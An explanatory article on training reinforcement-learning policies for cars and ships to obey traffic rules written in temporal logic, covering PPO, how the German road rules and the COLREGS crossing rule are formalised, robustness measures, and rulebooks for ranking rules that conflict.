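# Reinforcement learning under traffic rules written in temporal logic, for cars and ships

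## Background: learning by trial and error, traffic law and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a control policy by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Researchers use RL to control cars and ships, where a good policy has to reach its destination and obey traffic law. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, lets them write that law precisely enough for a program to check. Combining RL with traffic law is difficult because a learner that tries actions at random will also try unlawful ones.

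### The learning problem

The standard model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on anything earlier (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) trained policies for a simulated container vessel that has to reach a goal area about 4.5 km away while a second vessel comes close to its path. The vessel the policy controls is called the ego vessel (on the road, the ego vehicle). At each step the policy receives 27 values, including the ego vessel's speed and heading, its distance to the goal, and the distance and bearing of any traffic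 within 8 km. It then picks one of seven accelerations and one of seven turning rates. Each step lasts 10 seconds, and an attempt lasts at most 170 steps. The policy gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for a collision, 40 for stopping and 25 for running out of time. Smaller amounts at every step reward progress towards the goal and penalise unusual speeds.

The learner's score for an attempt, its return, is the sum of these rewards with later ones scaled down:

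return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route scores slightly better. Penalties shrink in the same way. With the same γ, a 50-point penalty for a collision 15 steps ahead, which is two and a half minutes for the ship, counts as 43 points. A lower γ gives later rewards and penalties less weight. With steps of a tenth of a second, Murphy equates γ = 0.95 with a horizon of about 2 seconds, or about 28 metres of road at 50 km/h.

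The learner is looking for a policy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a probability distribution over actions given the state, written π(a | s). An untrained ship policy might give every turning rate roughly the same probability, while a trained one puts most of the probability on a few. RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the outcomes that the policy's randomness and the surroundings might produce. This average can be high even if rare runs end very badly, and traffic law affects it only if somebody builds the law into the rewards or the available actions.

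### How PPO explores

Krasowski and Althoff used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method. A neural network computes the action probabilities, and training directly adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. PPO alternates between collecting experience and learning from it.

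To collect experience, the program runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once, and draws each action at random according to π(a | s). OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide for practitioners, describes this sampling as how the algorithm explores. If an action has a probability of 2% in a given state, the program takes it about once in fifty visits to that state, even if the action breaks a traffic rule.

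To learn from the experience, the program estimates the advantage of every sampled action, meaning how much better things went than the learner's running estimate for that state. A positive advantage pushes the action's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The part that PPO added is a limit on the size of the push. Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

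min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose a hard turn to the right had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further gains nothing in this round. If the turn went badly, the gain from lowering its probability runs out at 0.08. The program then discards the old data and collects more with the updated policy.

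The limit makes a large difference in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit, it was −0.39, because training on one task produced a policy far worse than a random one.

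During training the policy usually becomes less random, and it can settle on a mediocre habit because it no longer tries the alternatives. To counter this, PPO can include a bonus that rewards the policy for staying random. This randomness is awkward in traffic because it produces forbidden manoeuvres as well as better ones, and the learner gets evidence that an action is bad only after taking it. Krasowski and Althoff call random exploration inherently unsafe and say this is why developers mostly train and test RL agents in simulation.

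### Always, eventually, until

A collision penalty needs only a test for whether two hulls or bodies touch. Many traffic rules need more than that, because they concern what must happen after what. Linear temporal logic (LTL) handles such rules. Its formulas start from predicates, basic statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the ego vehicle's speed is below 30 mph". They join predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and they add operators about time. Three of these carry most traffic rules:

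- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give an example that uses two of them. With shortened names for the predicates it reads

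G( road → (slow U pavement) )

or in English: whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. Take a trace (a record of the predicates over time) of five steps, in which the pedestrian steps off the kerb at step 2 and is across by step 4.

| Step | road | slow | pavement | slow U pavement | road → (slow U pavement) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
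| 1 | no | no | yes | true | true |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | true | true |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | true | true |
| 4 | no | no | yes | true | true |
| 5 | no | no | yes | true | true |

The "until" column is easiest to fill in from the bottom. It is true at a step if "pavement" is true there, or if "slow" is true there and the "until" is true one step later. Steps 5 and 4 are true because the pedestrian is on the pavement. At step 3 the pedestrian is on the road, but the car is slowing and step 4 is true, so step 3 is true. Step 2 is true for the same reason. Step 1 is true because the pedestrian hasn't left the pavement yet. For the last column, the "until" needs to be true only when someone is on the road, at steps 2 and 3. That column is true on every line, so the whole formula, with its G, is true at step 1.

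If one entry changes, so that the car stops slowing at step 3, the "until" fails there because neither "pavement" nor "slow" is true. It also fails at step 2, which relied on step 3. The last column then contains two false entries, so the G fails and the car has broken the rule, even though it braked when the pedestrian stepped out.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses only the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. Signal temporal logic (STL) also adds real-valued signals, such as speeds, and a number called robustness that measures the margin of compliance.

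### Rules that a finite trace can break

LTL formulas apply to infinite traces, but a recording or simulation is always finite. Suppose the recording of the first trace stopped at step 3, with the pedestrian still on the road and the car still slowing. The car hasn't broken the rule, but it hasn't satisfied it either, because the formula also requires the pedestrian to reach the pavement eventually.

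*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction between safety and liveness exact. It treats a property as the set of infinite traces that comply with it. In a safety property, every trace that fails to comply has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can make compliant. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls that stretch a bad prefix. In a liveness property, every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that complies, so there are no bad prefixes. "Never collide" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a collision can undo it. "Eventually reach the harbour" is a liveness property because a ship that has circled for a year may still arrive.

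Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is a clear example. The safety part of "slow until pavement" is that the car never stops slowing before the pedestrian is across, and the liveness part is that the pedestrian eventually gets across, which the car does not control. The altered trace violated the safety part at step 3.

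Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The car eventually stops" has no bad prefix, but for "the car stops within 5 seconds", any trace that runs past 5 seconds without a stop is one. A program that watches the car can therefore report a violation when the time is up, which it could never do without the deadline. Formal traffic rules use deadlines heavily. In Krasowski and Althoff's rule for crossing encounters, the vessel that must give way has 130 seconds to carry out its turn, with 60 for judging the situation and 70 for the manoeuvre.

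Deadlines don't quite fit the Markov restriction. Whether the 130 seconds have passed depends on when the encounter began, which can't be determined from the vessels' present positions. Murphy notes that enlarging the state can always fix this, and here adding a timer would be enough.

The word "safety" causes some confusion in this literature because its formal meaning differs from its everyday one. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" is formally a safety property, although changing lanes is often safe. A car can also satisfy "never collide" by staying parked, so only the reward for reaching a destination trains the learner to move.

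### What the law adds to avoiding collisions

A policy that avoids collisions also needs to follow traffic law, mainly because other people plan on the assumption that everyone follows it. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (2023) argues that, on roads, vehicles that plan mainly to avoid collisions will confuse human drivers, lose their trust and may even cause accidents in mixed traffic. In its experiments, a planner that monitored and corrected violations raised the vehicle's overall compliance rate from 13.85% to 84.46%, which suggests that a planner built for other goals does not automatically drive lawfully.

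Traffic rules at sea depend even more on each party behaving as the others expect. In many encounters, the 1972 collision regulations, known as COLREGS, require the give-way vessel to manoeuvre and the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff observe that these rules implicitly assume both vessels comply. The captain of the give-way vessel picks a turn that clears the other ship's present course, so a stand-on vessel that swerves out of caution can steer into the give-way vessel's new path. The give-way turn must also be large enough for others to recognise, which Krasowski and Althoff formalise as at least 20 degrees. A series of small corrections might avoid a collision but leave the other captain unsure what the give-way vessel is doing.

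Accidents also raise the question of liability. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, stress that an automated vehicle has to provide a legally defensible explanation for a manoeuvre such as overtaking or yielding, particularly after a crash. A high average reward does not provide such an explanation for an individual manoeuvre.

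Most work on verified driving aims to guarantee legal safety. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines this to mean that the autonomous vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. This is weaker than guaranteeing no collisions, because a lorry can still run into the back of a legally safe car waiting at a red light.

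Nobody has found a way to guarantee more than legal safety in ordinary traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls the claim that a self-driving car among human drivers will never be in an accident "Utopia". A driver who had to allow for the worst case from everyone else could not drive at all, because any oncoming car might cross the centre line at the last moment. People therefore make reasonable assumptions about each other, and legal safety takes those assumptions from the law. In *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), the program computes the areas that other road users could reach, leaves out behaviour that would make them solely responsible for a crash, and keeps the ego vehicle clear of the rest. According to the paper, the resulting guarantee covers the next one or two seconds.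 It also depends on how well the law has been formalised.

### Why learn the policy at all

Existing planners that compute a path by optimisation handle some rules well. For example, they can directly enforce a minimum following distance, which is a plain inequality, d ≥ d_min. Temporal formulas are harder. If the planner works in steps of 10 seconds, "turn within 130 seconds" means turning at any of 14 steps, from step 0 to step 13, and each further "eventually" in the rule multiplies the number of combinations. Krasowski and Althoff report that temporal logic often produces constraints that are hard for optimisation-based planners to solve. Model predictive control, a common planner of this type, also has to solve its problem repeatedly while the vehicle moves.

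RL moves most of that computation into training. Afterwards, choosing an action takes one pass through a neural network, which in the ship example has two layers of 64 units. However, training only pushes the reward up, so including penalties for breaking rules in the reward can make violations rarer but doesn't rule them out.

Building or assessing a learner that obeys traffic law takes more than training. Developers have to translate the legal text into formulas, set an order of priority for rules that conflict, and check that a vehicle can obey them at all. Measuring how often an unconstrained learner breaks the rules then gives a baseline for any remedy. Developers can write the rules into the reward or add a shield, a component that checks each of the policy's actions and blocks or changes unlawful ones before they reach the vehicle. A shield must account for everything other traffic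 might lawfully do, which requires quite different reasoning on a motorway than on the open sea. The last step is to search for situations in which the trained policy still breaks a rule.

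## Writing a traffic rule as a formula

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) turns rules for dual carriageways from the German road traffic regulations (the StVO) into formulas. Section 4(1), a typical example, requires drivers to keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, so that they can "pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops". A court can apply that wording after a crash, but a program that checks a car several times a second needs the formula to specify how many metres are sufficient, which vehicle counts as the one ahead, and what happens when another car moves into the gap.

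In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalize each traffic rule in four steps. They collect the legal sources, restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, define the predicates it needs, and join the predicates into a formula. They must then set the formula's numerical parameters and try it on recorded traffic.

### Settling what the words mean

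Lawyers can check the ordinary-language restatement, which often splits one provision into several rules. Section 4(1) also restricts when a driver may brake, so Maierhofer and colleagues wrote one rule about distance and another about unnecessary braking.

Esterle and colleagues give every rule the form

G( premise → conclusion )

The premise describes when the rule applies, and the conclusion describes what the ego vehicle must then do. Exceptions go into the premise, each preceded by "not". For example, the StVO forbids overtaking on the right but lets traffic on the right move faster in dense traffic, acceleration lanes and lanes that branch off. The premise therefore contains "not in dense traffic and not in an acceleration lane and not in a diverging lane", plus a condition about built-up areas. Permissions have no formula of their own in this scheme and appear only as exceptions to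 prohibitions. Manas and colleagues describe an older alternative, deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission and can treat a law as one that a driver may sometimes justifiably break.

Courts have settled what some of the vague words mean. The StVO doesn't define overtaking, but Esterle and colleagues point out that German courts count passing alone, so a car that stays in the right lane and drives past someone in the left lane has overtaken. Earlier researchers took overtaking to mean changing lane, passing and moving back. The StVO also requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the one it overtakes. A court set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other figure to use.

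Where no ruling gives a number, developers choose their own, and their choices differ. Esterle and colleagues call traffic dense if a vehicle has at least eight others within 20 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues require at least three slow vehicles ahead in the same lane, with "slow" meaning up to 10 km/h for congestion, 30 km/h for slow-moving traffic and 60 km/h for a queue. Four cars crawling in single file are congestion under the second definition but not dense traffic under the first, so creeping past the last of them on the right would be lawful under only one of the definitions.

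### What each logic adds and costs

LTL is enough for rules about order. In the ban on passing on the right, the conclusion is

not( behind and X( behind U (right U in_front) ) )

where X means "at the next step" and the other names give the ego vehicle's position relative to another vehicle. The sequence inside the outer brackets is a pass on the right: the ego vehicle is behind, then alongside on the right, then in front. Esterle and colleagues use a program that converts such a formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with arrows between them. A monitor then only has to follow one arrow per time step, which is cheap. The formula is indifferent to whether the pass takes three seconds or three minutes.

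LTL can express a deadline only by listing every time step at which the vehicle could meet it, so the formula has to change if the step length does. *TR2MTL* (2024), a paper on translating traffic rules with a language model, calls LTL unsuitable for durations and uses MTL instead.

MTL attaches a time interval to each operator, so F[0,130] φ means that φ holds at some moment in the next 130 seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues also use operators that refer to the past. O[0,3] φ ("once") means that φ held at some moment in the last 3 seconds, and P φ ("previously") means that it held at the previous step. To write a rule this way, developers must supply numbers that the law rarely contains.

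STL builds its predicates from real-valued signals. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, give the example G[2,3](v > 5), which means that the speed v exceeds 5 at every moment between 2 and 3 seconds from now. Since v is a number, a program can also compute by how much it exceeds 5. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, chose STL for this reason, arguing that real driving involves degrees of compliance that a yes-or-no result doesn't capture. But every predicate then needs a numerical margin, even one like "is in the same lane", which has no obvious margin. Researchers have also defined margins for MTL, so the two logics are not sharply distinct.

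### The German safe-distance rule

Maierhofer and colleagues restate the distance rule like this. The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead in its lane, even if one or several of them stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the ego vehicle has a fixed time t_c to restore it. Their formula, R_G1, with shortened names, is

G( same_lane and in_front and not O[0, t_c]( cut_in and P(not cut_in) ) → safe_distance )

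The innermost part, "cut_in and P(not cut_in)", is true only at the step when a cut-in begins, because the other vehicle is cutting in now and wasn't one step earlier. Adding O[0, t_c] in front changes the meaning to "a cut-in began within the last t_c seconds", and the "not" makes that an exception. The predicate cut_in is itself a formula, which is true if the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, one of those lanes is the ego vehicle's, and the other vehicle is pointing towards the ego vehicle's side.

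Maierhofer and colleagues set t_c to 3 seconds. Suppose a car starts to cross the lane marking at second 10 and leaves a gap of 20 metres where 32 would be safe. Until second 13 the premise is false, so the ego vehicle is not in violation. After that the premise is true again, and if the gap is still 20 metres, the ego vehicle is breaking the rule, even though the other driver made the gap too short.

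The predicate safe_distance compares the gap with

d_safe = v²/(2|a|) − v_obs²/(2|a_obs|) + v·t_d

The ego vehicle's speed is v, its hardest braking is a and its reaction time is t_d, while v_obs and a_obs are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. A vehicle that brakes steadily from speed v needs v²/(2|a|) metres to stop. The formula subtracts the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead from that of the ego vehicle, then adds the distance the ego vehicle covers before it starts to brake.

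Take an ego vehicle at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with both able to brake at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds:

- The ego vehicle's braking distance is 900/16 = 56.3 m.
- The other car's braking distance is 625/16 = 39.1 m.
- The ego vehicle travels 30 × 0.5 = 15 m before it brakes.

So d_safe = 56.3 − 39.1 + 15 = 32.2 m. If the gap is 28 m, the ego vehicle is about 4 m too close.

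The verdict depends heavily on the parameter values, none of which appear in section 4(1). Maierhofer and colleagues used a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, with braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the other. With those values the required distance falls to 24.2 m, so the same 28 m gap is lawful. Esterle and colleagues used a reaction time of 1 second, which would raise the required distance to 47.2 m if combined with braking at 8 m/s².

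The formula also compares only the points where the two vehicles stop. This is sufficient if the vehicle ahead brakes at least as hard as the ego vehicle, so Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the vehicle ahead can brake harder. If the ego vehicle could brake harder instead, the gap could be smallest while both were still moving, and they could collide even though their stopping points were far apart.

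### The crossing rule at sea

When two power-driven ships are crossing and risk colliding, COLREGS requires the one with the other on its starboard (right) side to give way. Krasowski and Althoff wrote what they believe was the first temporal-logic version of COLREGS in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021), and revised it in 2024. Both versions classify an encounter by the other ship's position, its relative orientation and whether the two ships are on a collision course. The ships are on a collision course in every encounter in this table.

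| Encounter, seen from the ego vessel | Position | Relative orientation | Duty of the ego vessel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head-on | Other ship within 5° of straight ahead | Opposite course, within 5° | Turn to starboard (so must the other ship) |
| Crossing, giving way | Other ship 5° to 112.5° to the right | Other ship points towards the left | Turn to starboard |
| Overtaking | Ego vessel behind the other ship, and faster | Courses within 67.5° of each other | Turn to either side |
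| Standing on | Other ship 5° to 112.5° to the left, or overtaking | Other ship points towards the right, or is overtaking | Keep course |

COLREGS specifies the 67.5° but leaves the width of the front sector open, and the literature uses 5° or 10°. The choice can reverse a ship's duty. If a faster ship is 6° to the left of the ego vessel's bow and its course is 9° away from directly opposite, the ego vessel has to keep its course under the 5° setting. Under the 10° setting, the encounter is head-on and the ego vessel has to turn.

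The collision-course predicate uses a construction from robotics called a velocity obstacle, which assumes that both ships keep their course and speed. It takes three steps:

1. Draw a circle around each ship. Shrink the ego vessel to a point and add its radius to the other ship's circle.
2. From that point, draw the two lines that just touch the enlarged circle. Any relative motion that points between the lines ends in a collision.
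3. Shift this cone by the other ship's velocity, so that a program can test the ego vessel's own velocity directly. If the velocity lies inside the shifted cone, the ships are on a collision course.

A second condition excludes collisions more than seven minutes away by requiring the relative speed to be at least the distance divided by 420 seconds. The 2021 paper prints this inequality backwards, which would select the encounters that are too far away to count, but its worked example fits the 2024 version. In that example, two ships crossing at right angles, each at 7.7 m/s (15 knots), approach each other at 10.9 m/s, so the encounter begins when they are about 4.6 km apart.

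In 2024, Krasowski and Althoff also widened the circle so that passing within about two ship lengths counts as a collision course. They allowed for the ego vessel being up to 1 m/s faster or slower.

With these predicates in place, their 2024 rule for the give-way vessel in a crossing is

G( persistent_crossing → ( F[0,130] starboard_turn and F[60,200] not collision_course ) )

where persistent_crossing stands for "not crossing and G[10,60] crossing". With steps of 10 seconds, this means that the ships are not in a crossing encounter now but will be at every step from the next one until second 60. A ship obviously can't observe the next minute, so Krasowski and Althoff predict it by assuming that both vessels keep their course and speed. These are the 60 seconds allowed for judging the situation. The rule's timetable is as follows.

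| Seconds | What the formula looks for |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No crossing encounter yet |
| 10 to 60 | A crossing encounter at every step, otherwise the rule doesn't apply |
| 0 to 130 | At some step, a total turn of at least 20° to starboard |
| 60 to 200 | At some step, no collision course |

The last two conditions are separate because a 20° turn may not be enough to end the collision course. When two equally fast ships cross at right angles, a 20° turn changes the direction of their relative motion by only 10°. Suppose the enlarged circle has a radius of 600 m. At second 60, the two ships in the example are 3.9 km apart and the cone reaches about 9° to either side of the line between them, so the turn is just enough. If the ego vessel waits until the deadline at second 130, the ships are 3.2 km apart and the cone reaches 11°, so the vessel has to turn more than 20°. But the formula requires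 only one step without a collision course, so a ship that briefly clears the cone meets the condition.

This rule has three versions, which differ slightly in wording. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) produced the third when they translated the rule into STL in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*.

| Version | Window for the turn | Window for the resolution | What must end |
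| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 0 to 120 s | 60 to 180 s | The crossing encounter |
| 2024 | 0 to 130 s | 60 to 200 s | The collision course |
| 2025 | 60 to 130 s | 60 to 200 s | The collision course |

The change in the last column addresses the case where a crossing encounter ends, by definition, because the other ship has drifted out of the right-hand sector, but the two ships are still on a collision course. The change in the second column affects early manoeuvres. For example, a ship that turns at second 30 and returns to its old course by second 60 could meet the 2024 condition for the turn but not the 2025 one.

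### Computing robustness

Robustness extends the "4 m too close" of the safe-distance example to whole formulas. Müller and colleagues use the standard definition, which starts with a number for each predicate and works outwards. Write ρ for robustness:

- For a predicate, ρ is a margin that is positive when the predicate is true, such as the gap minus d_safe.
- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ and ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
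- ρ(φ or ψ) = the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(G φ) = the smallest ρ(φ) over all steps in the interval
- ρ(F φ) = the largest ρ(φ) over all steps in the interval

"Until" combines these. For φ U ψ, a program considers each step at which ψ might end the wait and takes the smallest value among ψ at that step and φ at all earlier steps. The robustness is the largest of these results. Suppose the margins of "slow" over three steps are 2, 1 and 1, and those of "pavement" are −3, −1 and 1. Ending the wait at the first step gives −3, at the second −1 (the smaller of −1 and 2), and at the third 1 (the smallest of 1, 2 and 1). So "slow until pavement" has a robustness of 1.

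A positive robustness means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative one means the trace violates it. If a car's distance margins over four seconds are 3, −4, −1 and 2 m, then "always keep a safe distance" has a robustness of −4 m, and "eventually keep a safe distance" has a robustness of 3 m. The first value depends only on the worst moment, so a car that is 4 m too close for one second gets the same score as one that is 4 m too close for an hour.

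### Rules that a vehicle obeys by default

In logic, "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. A ship that never meets another ship therefore obeys every crossing rule. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it can make a policy look much better than it is.

Müller and colleagues measured the effect by training a policy with PPO on random two-ship scenarios and testing it on 10,000 more, repeating the training with ten random seeds. On average, the policy complied with the give-way rules in 95.7% of the test scenarios. But a rule applied in only 21.0% of them, and in those the policy complied 78.3% of the time. The other 79% counted as compliant because no rule applied, so they didn't test the policy. A compliance rate for rules of this form means little without the share of cases in which the premise was true.

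Robustness inherits the problem. By the definitions above,

ρ(A → B) = the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B)

so a large positive value can mean that the ship gave way by a wide margin or that no other ship was anywhere near. Müller and colleagues use a variant called interface-aware STL, which reports two numbers. The input robustness is positive when the premise is false and measures how far the situation is from triggering the rule. The output robustness measures the margin of the conclusion when the rule applies, and it is infinite when it doesn't.

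"Until" can cause a similar problem, because φ U ψ is true immediately if ψ is already true, whether or not φ holds. Reimann and colleagues had this problem when they formalised the dangerous motorway situations in ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated driving. Their formulas describe situations such as a dangerous cut-in, so that a program can find them in driving logs. Most of the early formulas were trivially true for some recordings, such as those that began with the vehicles already dangerously close. They fixed this by requiring a period without danger at the start.

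### Margins in different units

Taking the smaller or larger of two numbers makes sense only if they are comparable, but traffic predicates mix metres, metres per second and radians. Suppose a ship is 2,000 m inside the right-hand sector and its course is 0.5 radians (29°) inside the range for a crossing. The robustness of "in the sector and pointing left" is the smaller number, 0.5. The ship could move almost 2 km towards the edge of the sector without changing the robustness, so a search or learner that relies on this number gets no information about position.

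Müller and colleagues convert every quantity into seconds by dividing distances by the ship's maximum speed, angles by its maximum turning rate and speeds by its maximum acceleration. Each value is then roughly the time the ship would need to change the predicate's truth value. For a ship with a top speed of 9.5 m/s and a maximum turning rate of 0.03 radians per second, the 2,000 m become 211 seconds and the 0.5 radians become 17 seconds. The angle still determines the result, but now because turning is the quickest way out of the encounter.

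Even when both halves of a rule are measured in the same unit, its robustness may not show how large the violation is. In the safe-distance rule, suppose a program measures "in the same lane" by how far the other car's body overlaps the ego vehicle's lane, and the overlap is 1 m. If the distance margin is about −4 m, the robustness of the implication is the larger of −1 and −4, which is −1. It would still be −1 if the gap shrank from 28 m to 10 m, because it now measures the other car's sideways position. To get −4 m, the program has to treat the premise as either true or false, or report the two halves separately, as interface-aware STL does.

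### Checking a formula against traffic and the law

Researchers usually test a finished formula on recorded traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles against their rules, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. Of these vehicles, 62.9% kept the safe distance throughout, 77.9% kept to the speed limits and 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. The low figure for distance could mean that the formula is too strict or that drivers follow too closely. Tailgating is the more likely explanation because the formula used lenient braking and reaction values, but the recordings alone can't confirm it.

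Other rules scored 100%, including the bans on stopping and on reversing. No vehicle in the recordings stopped or reversed, so the result shows that these two formulas don't raise false alarms, but not that they would catch an offender. The recordings had no slip roads, so Maierhofer and colleagues used a separate scenario to test a rule about making room for vehicles joining the motorway. One vehicle broke the rule and two obeyed it, so the scenario tested both possible verdicts.

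Esterle and colleagues corrected their predicates by replaying recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. They suggest that a violation rate near 100% probably points to an error in the formula. They also compared violations as a share of total driving time with violations as a share of the times when a rule's premise was true. For the rule on safe lane changes, whose premise is true only at the instant of the change, the first figure was almost zero and the second about one in four. Safe-distance violations took up about 8% of driving time in the German data and 4% in the Chinese. These figures aren't comparable with the 37% of vehicles in the motorway study, where one violation was enough for a vehicle to be counted.

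Krasowski and Althoff checked their 2021 ship rules against position reports from 1,298 vessels in three areas off the US coast, and on average 98% obeyed all of them. They expected this because ships on the open sea can usually stay far apart. For the same reason, the crossing rule probably never applied to many of these vessels, so they obeyed it vacuously. Position reports are also coarser than drone video. They arrive at irregular times, so the positions in between have to be interpolated, and they omit ships without a transmitter.

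These tests compare formulas with what people do, and people break the law. Checking a formula against the law itself is harder. Maierhofer and colleagues consulted lawyers and a legal commentary, while Esterle and colleagues leave expert verification of their legal analysis to future work. Earlier researchers used a theorem prover to show that the safe-distance predicate is correct, meaning that a car keeping that distance can stop in time if the assumptions about braking hold. The proof doesn't show that a court would accept those assumptions. Sometimes the law also doesn't specify enough to formalise. Under COLREGS, a vessel is expected to make a last-minute manoeuvre if the other vessel fails to act, but Krasowski and Althoff found that the rules don't define how to minimise the risk. They designed a manoeuvre themselves and do not claim to have verified that part.

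Developers sometimes make a formula stricter than the law because the strict version is easier to check. Huang and colleagues wrote a new rule for signs that forbid overtaking:

G( no_overtaking_sign → in_rightmost_lane )

A car alone in the left lane violates this formula even though it isn't overtaking anyone. This simplification is fairly safe for a learner, because obeying the formula also means obeying the sign. Dropping exceptions from a prohibition has the same effect. Huang and colleagues also removed the exceptions for slip roads and broad lane markings from the rule on passing on the right, because their recordings contained neither. However, both formulas would count too many violations if they were used to measure how often people break the law.

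Rules for junctions have needed more elaborate formal methods. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, cover German intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) instead uses a logic with its own notation for space, on the grounds that earlier work had formalised the timing of traffic rules but neglected their geometry. In the same line of research, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) turns the text of a rule into a diagram of the behaviour, and then into a timed automaton (an automaton with clocks). The diagram is an intermediate step, much like Maierhofer and colleagues' restated sentences.

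Writing these formulas takes a lot of expert labour, and language models could do some of it. *TR2MTL* is an early attempt, in which a model reasons from the text of a rule to an MTL formula. According to the paper, earlier automatic translation had mostly targeted LTL and first-order logic, without time limits. A program can easily check that the output is a well-formed formula, but checking that it means the same as the statute takes legal review and tests on traffic, as it does for formulas written by hand.

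*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) avoids the question by using the language model to propose driving actions instead, such as stopping in the current lane. A fixed table converts each action into an LTL formula, and the program combines it with traffic rules that people have already formalised. If the model makes an error, the result is a bad proposal, which the program can reject, and the traffic rules stay the same.

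## Ranking rules that conflict and checking that they can be obeyed

Even when every traffic rule is formalized correctly, a vehicle can still have no lawful option. Suppose a lorry has broken down in a lane with a solid line on its left. A car behind it can cross the line, squeeze past too close to the lorry, or wait and obstruct the road. If the rules forbid all three, every option is a violation, and a program that reports only "violated" cannot rank crossing the line above hitting the lorry. Rules can also conflict without an obstruction. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80, so that keeping to the limit and matching the traffic may both raise the risk of an accident.

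One way to handle conflicting rules is to write exceptions. Manas and colleagues describe a scheme in which the base rule forbids crossing a solid line and another layer permits it for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. Crossing is then lawful, and the program can record which exception applied. But somebody has to foresee every conflict, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) calls listing all the combinations cumbersome and often intractable. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs to consider. The alternative is to rank the rules, so that the more important one takes priority when two conflict.

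### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard way to rank conflicting rules, which they used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and grows with the severity of the violation. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. If all the outcomes are bad, the car still has to take the least bad one, so no situation counts as infeasible.

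Developers therefore have to think about what a rule should measure once the car is breaking it. If a speed rule gives 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above, a car doing 60 gains nothing by slowing to 50. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid the collision.

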